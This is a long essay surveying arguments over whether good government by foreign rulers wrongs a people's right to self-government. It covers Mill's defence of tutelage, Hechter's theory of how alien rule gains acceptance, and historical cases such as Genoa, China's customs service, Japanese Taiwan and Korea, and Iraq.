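# Good government by outsiders and the right of a people to govern itself

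## What the dispute is about

The benevolent-ruler test is a thought experiment in which one imagines foreigners ruling a people without the crimes that usually go with such rule, and then asks what objection is left. The test is useful because the record of colonialism is so bad that it is hard to see what else might be wrong with foreign rule. In King Leopold's Congo, for example, officials held men's families hostage until the men had brought in their quota of rubber, which anyone can condemn without a theory of self-government.

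In an invented case, a richer foreign state takes over the government of a small country, Tavra, after a civil war. Its officials keep the peace, build clinics, tax fairly by published rules, run honest courts and leave the local language and religion alone. Most Tavrans live longer and earn more than they did under their last government, and probably more than they would under the next one. But they cannot vote the administration out, and no Tavran assembly can change its laws. The dispute is about whether the Tavrans have a complaint. If they do, it is about something other than cruelty or theft, and those who think so have to explain what. Otherwise, colonialism was wrong only because colonisers governed badly.

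Some people have sincerely held the second view. The political philosopher Anna Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, describes reformers of the late colonial period who campaigned against lynching and forced labour but did not question colonial rule itself. One French critic of forced labour explained in 1934 that accepting colonisation as just in general was the reason to purify it. Stilz expects most people to find even a purified colonialism objectionable, but grants that someone who judges governments purely by results may disagree. Without further support, the test can do little more than show what a theory implies about Tavra. The verdict on Tavra is an intuition, and a sceptic can suspect that people who try to picture the good administration are picturing the historical ones instead.

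### Foreign rule, direct and indirect

Alien rule is government of a group by people it regards as outsiders, whether they imposed themselves or were invited. In *Alien Rule and Its Discontents*, the sociologist Michael Hechter (2013) defines it as the government of one cultural group by members of another. His definition covers colonies, foreign occupations and multinational states in which a discontented nation regards its rulers as alien, and he extends it even to corporations and families. Colonial rule is a narrower kind of alien rule, in which the outsiders hold legal authority over a people that remains distinct from them, as in Tavra.

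Butt (2013), in *Colonialism and Postcolonialism*, finds three features that recur in descriptions of colonialism: the subjugation of one people by another, the imposition of the coloniser's culture, and exploitation. The Tavran case leaves out the last two but keeps what Butt calls "the imposition of rule rooted in a separate political jurisdiction". The dispute is over whether that is enough to wrong anyone.

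Colonisers have governed in two main ways: directly, through their own officials, and indirectly, through local rulers who answered to them. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (Gerring and colleagues, 2011) treats these as ends of a continuum, depending on how much authority the stronger party delegates to the weaker. *Indirect Rule and Varieties of Governance* (Naseemullah and Staniland, 2016) shows how much indirect rule varied within British India. Some princes ran their states' internal affairs while owing allegiance to Britain, and their subjects had no recourse to British law. On the tribal frontier, the colonial state shared authority and policing with local leaders under special legal codes. Other districts were legally under direct rule, but local strongmen enforced the law.

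Suppose the foreign state withdraws its officials from Tavra and lets a Tavran prince run the clinics and courts, subject to its approval. This would resolve most of a complaint about foreigners holding office, but not a complaint about who has final authority. The foreign state would still have that authority, though its control would be harder to see.

### Acceptance and the right to rule

Writers on alien rule often use the word "legitimate" in two different senses. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a ruler is legitimate if the subjects believe in and accept the ruler's authority. In the moral sense, a legitimate ruler has a right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains both senses and describes a long debate over how far the two can be separated.

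A people may reject foreign rulers who offer better government. In July 1808 Joseph Bonaparte, whom French troops had just put on the throne of Spain, offered the country a constitution with an independent judiciary, a free press and an end to feudal privilege. Clerical overlords owned 3,148 Spanish towns and villages at the time, and their tenants were among the poorest in Europe. The peasants followed their priests and rose against the new king. In the *Introduction* to *Alien Rule*, Hechter (2014) concludes that they preferred poor rule by Spaniards to the promise of better rule by Frenchmen. So Joseph lacked legitimacy in the descriptive sense. The uprising does not show whether he also lacked a right to rule, just as contentment in Tavra would not show that its administrators had such a right.

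Theories of the moral sense lead to opposite conclusions about the same facts. John Locke made political authority depend on consent, which the Tavrans have not given. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if the other would better comply with the reasons that already apply to him by following the first person's directives than by relying on his own judgement. A Tavran who follows the administration's rules on clean water and safe building may well do better. Raz's condition includes no requirement about where the officials come from, so good foreign officials seem able to meet it.

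### Results, and objections that do not depend on them

Instrumental arguments for a form of government are based only on the results it produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* collects the best-known instrumental arguments for democracy. One is that rulers who need votes have to attend to more people's interests. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. John Stuart Mill thought that a share in power makes people active and self-reliant.

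All of these objections count against the administration in Tavra. Its officials have little to fear from ignoring bad news, and they may be worse officials in twenty years. But the objections depend on the facts. They weaken if the officials stay honest and attentive, and the same considerations may favour the foreigners if the only alternative is a local warlord. The objections are also not specific to foreigners, since all of them would apply to a Tavran general who could not be voted out.

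Allen Buchanan's version of this view, as Stilz presents it, allows a state to rule if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights by means that respect those rights. A group gains a claim to self-determination only as a remedy, when its government persists in serious injustice. A decent colonial government would therefore be allowed to rule. Buchanan adds that, to be fully legitimate, a state must use democratic procedures where the institutions for them exist. That requirement might give the Tavrans a vote, but it would not give them their own country.

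A non-instrumental objection does not depend on results. It is that something is wrong with the relation between the foreigners and the Tavrans, however well the clinics run. This objection may not always be decisive. Stilz, who accepts an objection of this sort, thinks that a group with only this kind of grievance has a weaker claim than one that also suffers abuse or lacks the vote, and that the weaker claim may not justify imposing very heavy burdens on others.

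### A person's vote and a people's claim

Giving the Tavrans a vote may not be enough, depending on what they can vote for. Stilz imagines that in 2011 France, instead of helping the Libyan rebels, had overthrown Qaddafi, annexed Libya and given every Libyan the full rights of a French citizen. Many people would think that France had wronged Libya, even though each Libyan would have a vote, which none had in any real sense under Qaddafi. Stilz argues that the dilution of each Libyan's vote, which would count among some 72 million others instead of 6 million, doesn't explain this. A single vote hardly ever decides anything in a large democracy, and no one thinks Germans are unfree because there are so many of them.

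Holding a referendum first does not help either. If the French and the Libyans vote together, the French majority can carry the annexation without anyone losing the right to vote, but Libya gets no separate say. Libya's claim to a separate say belongs to it as a group. Individual voting rights cannot satisfy that claim because they leave open which group the votes are counted in. Similarly, Ireland elected members to the British House of Commons from 1801 until independence in 1922, and France gave all adult Algerians the vote in the 1950s. Neither concession ended the demand for independence, though these cases are less clear-cut than the invented one because both peoples also resented past injuries.

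Collective self-government is a people making its own laws and institutions. Self-determination is a people's legal and moral claim to decide its political status and direction. Both definitions use the word "people", which could mean at least three things: a nation, which is a group with a common culture; a political community, whose members maintain a set of institutions together; or whoever lives in a given territory.

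How "a people" is defined determines who can complain of being denied self-government. Suppose Tavra contains two nations, and the smaller one would rather stay under the foreigners than live under the larger. If a people is a nation, each has its own claim, and the two claims conflict. If a people is the population of the territory, there is only one claim, and the larger nation can outvote the smaller. If a people is a political community, the number of claims depends on whether the two nations ever shared a political life, which is doubtful after a civil war.

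In decolonisation, the law defined a people by territory. Britain detached the Chagos Islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965 to make room for an American base, and between 1967 and 1973 it removed the inhabitants or kept them from returning. In *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), the International Court of Justice advised by thirteen votes to one that the detachment had left the decolonisation of Mauritius unfinished. The right to self-determination belonged to the people of the colony as a whole, and the Court treated the islanders' return as a matter of their human rights. Under another definition of a people, the Chagossians might have had their own claim to self-determination, possibly against Mauritius as well as Britain.

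### What states have promised

A century ago international law openly endorsed something like the Tavran administration. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant covered the territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost in the First World War. It described their inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves", made their well-being "a sacred trust of civilization", and handed their "tutelage" to "advanced nations", which would govern under a League mandate. Nineteenth-century liberals had already used the "civilizing mission", a supposedly temporary period of dependence, to reconcile equality with empire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on colonialism recounts.

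The League graded the mandates by what it took to be each people's stage of development. It provisionally recognised some former Ottoman communities as independent nations, subject to advice and assistance. In Central Africa the mandatory power governed outright, with duties to protect freedom of conscience and to ban abuses such as the slave trade. Mandatory powers could run South West Africa and some Pacific islands as part of their own territory. Every mandatory power sent the League an annual report, which a permanent commission examined. Article 22 of the League's Covenant sets no date for tutelage to end and no test of readiness. It mentions the wishes of the governed only once, on the choice of who should supervise the former Ottoman communities.

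The United Nations Charter of 1945 went part of the way towards recognising a people's right to govern itself. Article 1(2) lists among the organisation's purposes friendly relations based on "the principle of equal rights and self-determination of peoples". Yet Article 73 required states that held colonies only to develop self-government there, which still treated the colonised peoples as not yet ready to govern themselves.

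The break came on 14 December 1960, when the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), or Resolution 1514. Its third paragraph declares that a people's lack of political, economic, social or educational readiness must never be used as "a pretext for delaying independence". The fifth requires immediate steps to transfer all powers "without any conditions or reservations", so a coloniser may not make independence wait for good government, even if it sincerely believes the people unready. A companion resolution, 1541, allowed a people to choose free association or integration with another state instead of independence. The International Court of Justice has since called Resolution 1514 a defining moment and held that it declared a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

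In 1966 the two international covenants on human rights made self-determination a treaty right. Their common Article 1 says that all peoples have this right and by virtue of it "freely determine their political status". Courts have applied it more narrowly than the words "all peoples" suggest. Klabbers (2019), commenting on the Chagos opinion, argues that outside decolonisation it is mostly a right to be heard and taken seriously.

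These texts establish what states promised, but not why the promise was right. If only the law mattered, foreign tutelage would have been blameless in 1920 and wrong in 1961, even if nothing had changed for the people living under it. Butt distinguishes the question of whether colonial officials were bad people from the question of whether the people they ruled suffered an injustice. The standards of 1920 may excuse an official without showing that the official's subjects had no complaint.

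### The main answers

Mill thought that foreign rule could be justified for a time if it prepared a people for freedom. Hechter (2015), in *Legitimating Alien Rule*, argues that foreigners who govern effectively and fairly can win acceptance. Anti-colonial writers replied to the defenders of empire that good rule is no substitute for self-rule. Recent philosophers disagree about what makes colonialism wrong. Lea Ypi argues that terms of association are fair only if both sides have agreed to them. Stilz points to a people's interest in making its own institutions, and others to the insult of being treated as unfit to govern oneself. *So What's Wrong with Colonialism?* finds the distinctive wrong in colonisers' denial that the colonised and their traditions existed at all. Others reject all these accounts and hold that colonialism has no wrong of its own beyond the harms and crimes that came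 with it. The parties differ over whether gains in welfare could make up for the loss of self-government, and whether a more competent ruler would defeat the practical case for self-government. They also differ over control without a governor, through trade and finance or, more recently, through technical standards and AI systems that a country cannot replace, and over how much the dependent country's agreement matters.

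## Mill: foreign rule as preparation for self-government

John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher who wrote the best-known defence of individual liberty, worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf until Parliament ended its rule in 1858. He saw no contradiction between this work and his defence of liberty. In three works published between 1859 and 1861, he argued that some peoples could not yet govern themselves, and that foreigners could rightly rule them in the meantime if this made them able to govern themselves.

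Mill's argument for foreign rule starts from a case against interfering in other countries. *Fraser's Magazine* published his essay *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* in December 1859, and *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI* reprints it in full. In the first half, Mill complains about how English politicians talk about foreign policy and attacks their opposition to the Suez Canal. In the second half, he asks when one country may take part in another's quarrels.

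### Freeing a people from its own tyrant

Mill thinks a free country should usually not send troops to win a people's revolt against its own government, because the help would probably do the people no good. They benefit only if they can keep free institutions going afterwards. The only good test of that he knows is whether enough of them to win the war themselves are willing to face hardship and danger for their freedom, and foreign troops would prevent that test by winning the war for them.

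Mill raises the objection that a people can hardly learn to be free under a tyrant, and so may have to become free first. He agrees that this objection would be decisive if intervention really made a people free. But he argues that whoever runs the new government will control its revenue and soldiers, and that sooner or later a minister or general will try to keep power for good. Only citizens who would fight back can stop him. Without them, Mill expects free institutions to disappear within months or years, or to survive in name only. He thinks people develop the qualities they need through a long struggle, because they grow attached to what they have made sacrifices for and learn to put their country's interest above their own.

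For Mill, then, struggle is both evidence that a people is ready for self-government and the training that makes it ready. Foreigners might find other evidence of readiness, such as a good record in local councils, but that evidence could not replace the training. Mill supports neither claim with much history. His only examples at this point are unnamed countries that won their own freedom and then lost it, which suggests that struggle is not enough. It also does not always seem necessary. West Germany and Japan adopted democratic constitutions under Allied occupation in the 1940s, and both constitutions have lasted. Mill could reply that both countries had elected parliaments before, and that he gave such cases "little prospect" of success, not none.

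He allows several exceptions to the rule. A free country that faces attack by a coalition of despots may ally itself with the popular party in each of their countries. After winning a defensive war, it may refuse to make peace with a ruler who would remain a threat. Neighbours may also step into a long and evenly balanced civil war and demand a fair compromise.

The most relevant exception is for peoples whose tyrant is a foreigner, or a local ruler whom foreign troops keep in power. A people that loves liberty and is able to use it can still lose to a much larger army, so its defeat is not evidence of whether it is fit for liberty. Mill's example is Hungary, which seemed likely to win its war against Austria in 1849 until Russia sent an army to help the Austrians. He thinks England would have been right to tell Russia that it would take Hungary's side, though he doubts that England could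 prudently have done so without France.

This reasoning would condemn much of the British Empire if it applied everywhere. Mill writes that a government ought not to exist if it needs foreign support to make its own citizens obey, and British India could not have lasted long without British soldiers. He avoids the conclusion by restricting his argument to "civilized" peoples.

### The peoples Mill left out

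Mill gives two main reasons for excluding the peoples he calls barbarians. First, he argues that international morality depends on reciprocity and that they cannot be relied on to keep any rules. Second, he argues that conquest by foreigners is likely to benefit them, because independence generally holds back their development. He asks whether Gaul and Spain would have been better off if they had never belonged to the Roman Empire. He concludes that such peoples have no rights as nations, except a right to treatment that will fit them to become nations as early as possible. As individuals, they keep the ordinary protections of morality.

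The argument from reciprocity supports foreign rule only weakly. If a neighbour breaks every agreement, that may justify defending the border, but it does not justify running the neighbour's schools. Britain had also been signing treaties with Indian princes for decades, which would have been pointless if none of them could keep one. Mill's case therefore depends mostly on the claim that foreign rule benefits the people ruled. The claim about benefit also underlies *On Liberty* (1859), where Mill exempts "backward" societies, along with children, from his principle that nobody may coerce a person for that person's own good. In Mill's view, despotism over such a society is legitimate provided that it aims at improvement and actually achieves it. The exemption ends when people have become capable of improving through free and equal discussion.

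Mill was not consistent about when a people is ready to govern itself. *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) sets three conditions for representative institutions: a people must be willing to accept them, willing and able to preserve them, and willing and able to perform the duties they impose. A people could easily fail this test and still meet the standard of *On Liberty*, which is the capacity to improve through discussion. By Mill's account, Indians seem to have met that standard. Discussing a proposal for voluntary Bible lessons in Indian government schools, he predicts that Hindu parents would distrust any promise that the lessons were harmless, and he compares these parents with Irish Catholics, who would not send their children to schools that might make them Protestants. If Hindu parents respond to official assurances much as European parents do, it is hard to see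 why only the Europeans could improve through discussion.

Jennifer Pitts, in *A Turn to Empire* (2005), criticises Mill for dividing the world crudely into civilised and barbarous peoples. This is not quite fair to everything he wrote, since elsewhere he describes a long range of social conditions and thinks each needs a different kind of government. But a people either has a nation's rights, including independence, or has only the right to be prepared for them, so somebody has to decide where in the range those rights begin.

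Michael Walzer kept Mill's argument from struggle but dropped his line between "civilised" and "barbarous" peoples. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he applies the argument to political communities in general, with exceptions for helping peoples seeking to secede, countering another state's intervention, and stopping massacre or enslavement. This version counts against colonial rule, because it implies that outsiders cannot give a people self-government by governing it. Walzer's book helped to make Mill's essay a standard text on intervention, although Beaumont, in *John Stuart Mill on the Suez Canal and the limits of self-defence*, points out that Walzer used the essay very selectively. *A Few Words on Mill Walzer and Nonintervention* (2009) stresses how much Mill's reasoning depends on consequences. If foreign rule did reliably teach self-government, Mill's reasons for leaving peoples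 alone would not count against it.

### Ruling an empire and fighting to create one

Mill held that conquest may benefit a people, but Beaumont and Li (2022), in *J. S. Mill's Anti-Imperialist Defence of Empire*, argue that he did not think this made it permissible to conquer them. They distinguish empire, a political order in which one people rules another, from imperialism, which is aggressive expansion. On their reading, Mill thought that a civilised state may rule a less civilised people to prepare it for liberal democracy, but may not start a war to gain that rule.

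Beaumont and Li rely partly on Mill's grammar. Mill writes that it is probably for the benefit of some peoples "that they should be conquered", which Beaumont and Li take to mean that conquest would do those peoples good, not that anyone ought to conquer them. They also point to *On Liberty*, where Mill denies that a community has a right to force another to be civilised. They accept that he excused many wars, but think he excused them as responses to aggression. They also suggest that he could treat some Indian dynasties as foreign conquerors, so that British action against an abusive one would count as helping a people under a foreign yoke.

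Their reading fits Mill's account of Oudh, a kingdom in northern India. Mill says that Britain first broke the military power of the Indian states for its own security and then lent the princes British troops. Under this form of indirect rule, he argues, a prince who no longer feared revolt or invasion had no reason to govern decently. Mill concludes that Britain's power over Oudh made it responsible for the misrule and gave it a duty to govern there, a duty that it neglected for half a century and discharged by annexing the kingdom in 1856.

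Still, the distinction between ruling an empire and fighting to create one did little to restrain Britain. The British could describe each step towards control of India as defensive, as Mill did. According to Beaumont and Li, he also thought that civilised states could engage peacefully with distant peoples even though this made war with them more likely. A state that followed these rules scrupulously could still end up with an empire. The distinction also does not settle how long foreign rule may last. Even if the foreign state entered Tavra only to end the civil war, and everyone was grateful, it would still need a reason to be there twenty years later.

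### Why a foreign electorate governs badly

Mill expected foreign rule to go wrong in most of the ways its critics describe. In the chapter on dependencies, he writes that foreigners have to learn slowly what a local person of average ability knows by instinct. They depend on local informants without knowing whom to trust, and they tend to trust the servile. The people they rule suspect that nothing the foreigners do is for their good.

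Mill thinks the simplest remedy, a minister for India who answers to the British Parliament, would be about the worst arrangement possible. British voters know almost nothing about India and usually ignore it. When they do take an interest, they mostly interfere in the wrong place, pressing for religious measures that alarm Hindus or taking up the complaints of English settlers, who have friends and newspapers at home and regard any protection of Indians as an injury to themselves. Even voters who care about justice tend to hear from deposed tyrants and rich landlords, who can find advocates in London, rather than from the peasants those men oppressed, who can't.

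Mill's argument rests on the general principle that rulers have the strongest incentive to govern well when they answer to the people they govern. Making them answer to somebody else is as likely to do harm as good, though it does bring publicity, and one well-informed critic may be worth listening to.

Mill's solution was a permanent, specialised body like the East India Company, with the British government keeping only a right to inspect and veto. Its officials would enter young by competitive examination, begin in junior posts and spend their careers in the country. They would have no election to win and no party friends to reward. *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State* ends by crediting the Company with having suggested, just before Britain abolished it, the true theory of how to govern such a dependency.

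Mill had spent his career at the Company, so he was hardly a neutral judge of it, but his argument also has a gap. He infers that because the Company has no duty except to the governed, it has no interests to consider except theirs. But an organisation also has an interest in its own survival, and its officials have an interest in their careers. Mill saw part of this problem, and wanted the Viceroy to come from outside the service because every service develops prejudices of its own. His principle about accountability also counts against the Company, since Indians had no more control over its officials than over a minister in London. He admits that really good government is impossible in these conditions, and offers the Company only as the least bad choice.

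Mill treated the colonies with large European populations differently. He said Britain should let Canada and Australia separate if, after a full trial of union, they deliberately wished to. Meanwhile, he approved of their control over their own affairs, including all unappropriated land. But many of the people who lived on or near that land were not European, and self-government for the colonists gave power over these people to the same sort of settlers he thought most in need of restraint in India. In later letters he grew more worried about settlers' violence, especially in New Zealand.

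### Rule that has to end itself

The strongest version of Mill's position allows foreign rule only over a people that cannot yet sustain free institutions, and only if it is the form of government that does most to help them towards a more advanced stage. Being better than the last warlord is not enough. Mill calls rulers who do not even aim at this "selfish usurpers". In the chapter on what makes a government good, he allows "leading-strings", the straps that held up toddlers, only as a way of teaching a people to walk alone. A government can therefore succeed at one stage and still fail overall. He thinks the governments of ancient Egypt and China brought their peoples a long way and then left them unable to go further.

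This version would condemn the administration in Tavra if it did nothing except govern well, because clinics and honest courts would not make up for the people's lack of any part in government. Mill imagines a despot who makes good laws, appoints honest judges and taxes fairly. With no say in public affairs, the despot's subjects would have little reason to think about them and would stop caring about their country. Mill concludes that in a country that is at all advanced, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it weakens people more. He thinks it is better for humanity when people struggle against evils than when they put up with them, and he values popular government largely because it forms people who struggle.

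A foreign government could try to avoid this by allowing a free press, local self-government and elected advisory councils. Mill thinks political life would revive under a despot who did all this, but the people would hold their liberties "on sufferance", since the ruler could take them back at any time. Sooner or later the public would oppose the ruler on something important, and the ruler would have to give way or use force. Education leads to the same conflict, because any education that does more than turn people into machines eventually makes them want control of their own affairs. So if foreign rulers teach honestly and succeed, the people should come to demand that they leave. This is the best thing about Mill's position, because it gives a reason beyond the rulers' promise to expect the rule to end.

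### Whether a despot can teach freedom

Mill suggests that peoples at different stages need different lessons, so a foreign despot may have something to teach even if people learn self-government by struggling for it. A people with no settled government must first learn to obey, and a people used to slavery must learn to follow general laws as well as direct orders. A strong ruler might teach both lessons. The love of liberty that keeps a general from seizing power would come later, through struggle.

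This makes the two arguments consistent but leaves a problem about how foreign rule should end. Suppose the Tavrans have learned everything the administration can teach and now demand to govern themselves. If the foreigners leave at the first request, the Tavrans receive their freedom as a gift, which by Mill's own argument is unlikely to last. If the foreigners refuse, they will be fighting the people they came to educate, and they will probably win. Mill counts the irresistible force that protects rule by a more civilised people as one of its advantages. But in the case of Hungary he recognised that defeat by a far stronger foreign army shows nothing about a people's fitness.

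Rulers could perhaps teach self-government by resisting for a while and then giving way, but Mill does not recommend this. It is roughly what happened in Canada, where, as Mill tells it, Britain kept meddling until a rebellion led it to stop. He regards this as a British mistake.

Oudh is a harder case for Mill. In 1857, the year after its annexation, it became one of the main centres of the Indian rebellion, and many of its people risked their lives to end British rule. Mill could have replied that they fought for a deposed dynasty rather than a parliament, and so were not showing a love of free institutions. But he defended the annexation in 1859 without mentioning the rising. If willingness to face danger is the best test of fitness for freedom, a foreign ruler ought at least to ask what such a rising shows before putting it down.

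### Who decides that a people is ready

The ruling country has reasons to delay deciding that a people is ready to govern itself. Its officials would lose their posts, and its merchants and soldiers may have much more to lose. Mill names no outside judge and sets no date. He treats the people's own deliberate wish as enough for Canada and Australia, but offers nothing similar for India. Much of the official evidence about India's progress came from the East India Company itself. Mill wrote the Company's long memorandum on the improvements it had made when Parliament was about to end its rule.

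A ruler who wants to stay can also treat almost any evidence as a sign that the people are unready. If they are quiet, he can say they do not value liberty enough to fight for it, and if they revolt, he can say they cannot yet settle their differences by discussion. Karuna Mantena, in *Alibis of Empire* (2010), traces something like this in British thought after 1857. As attempts at reform fell short, many of their disappointed supporters blamed the nature of Indian society, and the failure became a reason for continuing to rule. Mill did not intend this, but his argument makes it easy because it allows foreign rule for as long as the people remain unready.

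An outside judge of readiness would help a little. In 1931, as Britain prepared to end its mandate over Iraq, the League of Nations adopted general conditions for ending a mandate, which included a settled government and the ability to keep order. Under Resolution 1514, by contrast, unreadiness is never a reason to delay independence. That rule may sometimes free a people before it can keep its freedom, which Mill would have considered a serious harm. Yet his argument about accountability gives the rule some support, since it implies that rulers who answer only to themselves or to people at home are bad judges of what their subjects need.

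Mill's standards at least let an observer recognise failure. Foreign rule fails if the people are no more able to run their institutions after a generation than they were at the start, or if the ruler holds back education because educated people make demands. It does not fail merely because it keeps some local customs. Tunick argues in *Tolerant Imperialism* that Mill wanted legal rights, toleration and a commercial society in India and did not want to force Indians to become like the English.

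It is harder to say whether Mill's own plan for India could have passed this test. He told a parliamentary committee in 1852 that Britain should appoint Indians to high office as they became qualified. But in the chapter on dependencies he wants an Englishman as Viceroy and reserves the posts that need Indian experience for officials sent out from Britain in their youth. He doesn't explain there how Indians would get practice in governing. Earlier in the same chapter, he argues that Britain should open every branch of its service to colonists, because excluding even one person because of where they come from insults the whole community. If the administration in Tavra followed his plan for India, Tavrans could spend fifty years under excellent officials without ever holding the posts where they could show they were ready to govern themselves.

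## Hechter: foreign rulers can earn acceptance

Mill judged foreign rule by whether it prepared a people for freedom, and gave little weight to what the people thought of their rulers. The sociologist Michael Hechter asks when people accept rulers they regard as outsiders. In *Alien Rule*, Hechter (2013) argues that foreign rulers can become legitimate to the degree that they govern effectively and fairly. He uses "legitimate" in the descriptive sense, meaning that the people accept their rule.

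Hechter thinks that the evidence for a general hostility to foreign rule is "overdrawn", although many writers on nationalism assume that people would rather be ruled badly by their own kind than well by foreigners. The Spanish peasants who rose against Joseph Bonaparte do fit this assumption. Hechter also points out that if people cared more about who their rulers are than about how well they govern, we would all be liable to get worse government than we could have had.

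Hechter's *Preface* (2013) calls the book a "preliminary foray". The idea came from a conference he organised in 2005, when American troops were in Iraq and he found that hardly anyone was studying foreign rule as a general phenomenon. He expects foreign rule to matter more because he thinks that only international authorities can deal with problems such as climate change and epidemics, and such authorities are outsiders in every country.

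### What counts as effective and fair

Hechter defines government as effective to the degree that citizens have access to a growing economy and an ample supply of "culturally appropriate collective goods". Collective goods are things people use in common, such as public order, roads and schools. To be culturally appropriate, they must suit the people who use them. Excellent schools that taught only in the foreign rulers' language would have little value to parents who wanted their children taught in their own language.

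Hechter considers government fair to the degree that rulers follow procedural justice. Psychologists who study it, such as Tom Tyler, usually mean that officials apply the same rules to everyone, listen before they decide and treat people with respect. People who lose a case under such procedures are more likely to accept the result. Neither of Hechter's conditions requires a vote or any power to dismiss the rulers. The administration in Tavra meets both conditions reasonably well, so his theory predicts that most Tavrans will come to accept it.

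The theory would be hard to refute if a revolt always counted as proof that the government had not been fair enough or that its schools had not been suitable enough. To test it, researchers have to measure how well the foreigners govern without looking at how the people react.

### Why foreigners would bother to govern well

Hechter distinguishes alien rulers whom a people elects or invites from those imposed on it. An invited ruler has an obvious reason to govern well, since the people who hired him can decline to renew his contract. Imposed rulers have no such reason, and Hechter does not expect them to govern well out of kindness. In *Internal Colonialism, Alien Rule, and Famine in Ireland and Ukraine*, Hechter (2021) writes that alien rulers take a territory for land, labour, markets or security, and never to improve the lives of its inhabitants.

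Hechter nevertheless thinks that imposed rulers can gain acceptance if they benefit from governing well. Economists call an arrangement incentive compatible if each party does best for itself by acting on its true preferences. Hechter names two benefits that could align a foreign ruler's interests with the people's. A prosperous territory may make the ruling country richer, and if a valuable territory could plausibly break away, the ruling country may govern it better to keep it.

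His most extreme example is Denmark under German occupation. Until 1943, Germany let the Danes keep their own government in return for food, airfields and other goods. Hechter attributes the survival of most Danish Jews largely to Germany's wish for a cheap occupation. Good intentions cannot explain it. But such an incentive protects people only as long as the ruler finds the arrangement worthwhile, and the Danes had no say in when that would change.

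In the book's *Conclusion* (2014), Hechter observes that occupiers who plan to leave soon have little reason to invest in government that might win people over, since they need only enough order to get what they came for. He says the record of alien rulers is often "lamentable" and that exploitative regimes will not gain legitimacy. His thesis is therefore a poor defence of historical colonialism, most of which he regards as exploitative.

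### Genoa's hired magistrates

The medieval republic of Genoa is the clearest case of invited rule. Rival clans had repeatedly fought for control of the city, and from the 1190s Genoa hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern it. The economic historian Avner Greif describes the terms in *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006). The podestà normally served for a year and brought his own judges and soldiers. He could not do business in the city or marry into a local family, and auditors examined his conduct before he left.

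Hechter compares Genoa before and after it adopted this system. He credits the podestà with settling the conflict between the clans and with substantially higher economic growth for over a century. He thinks, plausibly, that being foreign was an advantage, because any Genoese governor would have belonged to one side or another. The growth is weaker evidence, since Mediterranean trade was expanding anyway and Venice became rich under its own doges.

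Genoa's case is also very different from Tavra's. The podestà governed the Genoese, but the Genoese chose him, paid him and sent him home. If the Tavrans had hired their foreign administrators on yearly contracts, most of the objections to the administration would disappear. So Genoa shows that people can accept foreigners in office, which is different from accepting a foreign state's final authority over them.

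This kind of arrangement leads Hechter to speculate about an international market in governance, in which countries could hire competent governments from abroad. A badly governed country might gain a great deal, but the people who would have to sign the contract are often the ones governing it badly.

### Foreigners in China's customs houses

The Chinese Maritime Customs Service is harder to classify as either invited or imposed. Li Cao (2026), in *Legal Order from Disorder*, traces it to a makeshift arrangement by the British, American and French consuls in Shanghai in 1854, when rebellion had disrupted customs collection there. It became a branch of the Chinese government, but most of its senior officials were foreigners, and its legal basis lay partly in treaties China signed under military pressure.

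Hechter counts the service as a success because it provided a wide range of public goods and helped prop up first the Qing dynasty and then the republic, until 1949. Cao's account supports part of this. Under Robert Hart, its long-serving Inspector General, the service ran on written rules that became a model for later administrative reforms. It also supported the teaching of international law and helped negotiate more than sixty treaties and agreements.

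Cao thinks Hart's ultimate aim was the well-being of the service itself. Hart resisted interference from the British authorities, but he also sidelined the Chinese superintendents who were supposed to share control. The service could therefore both advise the Qing court and be, as Cao puts it, an "accessory to the invasions of Western powers". Hart's service was about as professional as the permanent body Mill wanted for India, but it still had interests of its own.

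The case also leaves unclear who accepted foreign control of the customs. The Qing court had good reason to value honest collectors who sent it revenue, but that is little evidence that the Chinese merchants who paid the duties accepted the arrangement, and many Chinese nationalists came to see it as a humiliation.

### Japan in Taiwan and Korea

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945 and Korea from 1910 to 1945, and met more nationalist resistance in Korea. Hechter, Matesan and Hale (2009) ask why in *Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea*. Because both colonies had the same ruler, Japanese culture or ideology alone cannot explain the difference.

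They separate the supply of people willing to resist from the demand for national self-determination. They expect supply to grow when foreign rulers strip local elites of authority and give them little reason to collaborate, and demand to shrink when the rulers govern fairly and effectively. Their findings broadly fit these expectations. Resistance was greatest early in each occupation, and weaker where local elites had more opportunities and where government was fairer.

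A rival explanation is that Koreans had a state of their own to lose. Korea had been a kingdom for centuries, while Taiwan had been an outlying part of the Qing empire. Causation could also run the other way, since it is easier to govern fairly when fewer people are rebelling.

The theory itself also gives a reason to doubt that weak resistance in Taiwan meant acceptance. If Japan kept Taiwan quiet by giving landowners and notables a stake in its rule, weak resistance shows that potential leaders had been co-opted. Ordinary Taiwanese might have resented the Japanese as much as Koreans did but had nobody to organise them. Fair government and co-opting elites both reduce resistance, but only fair government does so by improving people's opinion of their rulers.

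### Iraq under two occupations

Iraq is mainly a case of failure. *Attaining social order in Iraq* (2008), which Hechter wrote with Nika Kabiri, begins with Arnold Wilson, the British official in charge there in 1918. Wilson chose direct rule through a central bureaucracy over governing through the tribal chiefs, and he lost his job because of a massive rebellion two years later.

The Americans made a similar choice in 2003 when they dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of the ruling Baath party from public posts. In *Dynamics of Military Occupation* (2013), Hechter notes that native elites typically lose some authority under occupation, which gives them a strong reason to resist. He also cites evidence that conquest is more likely to lead to resistance and civil war when it wrecks a country's infrastructure, as the invasion of Iraq did. From about 2006 the Americans began paying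 Sunni tribal leaders to fight alongside them, and violence later fell sharply. This fits the idea that foreigners do better when they work through local leaders, although the some 30,000 extra troops the United States sent in 2007 may also have helped.

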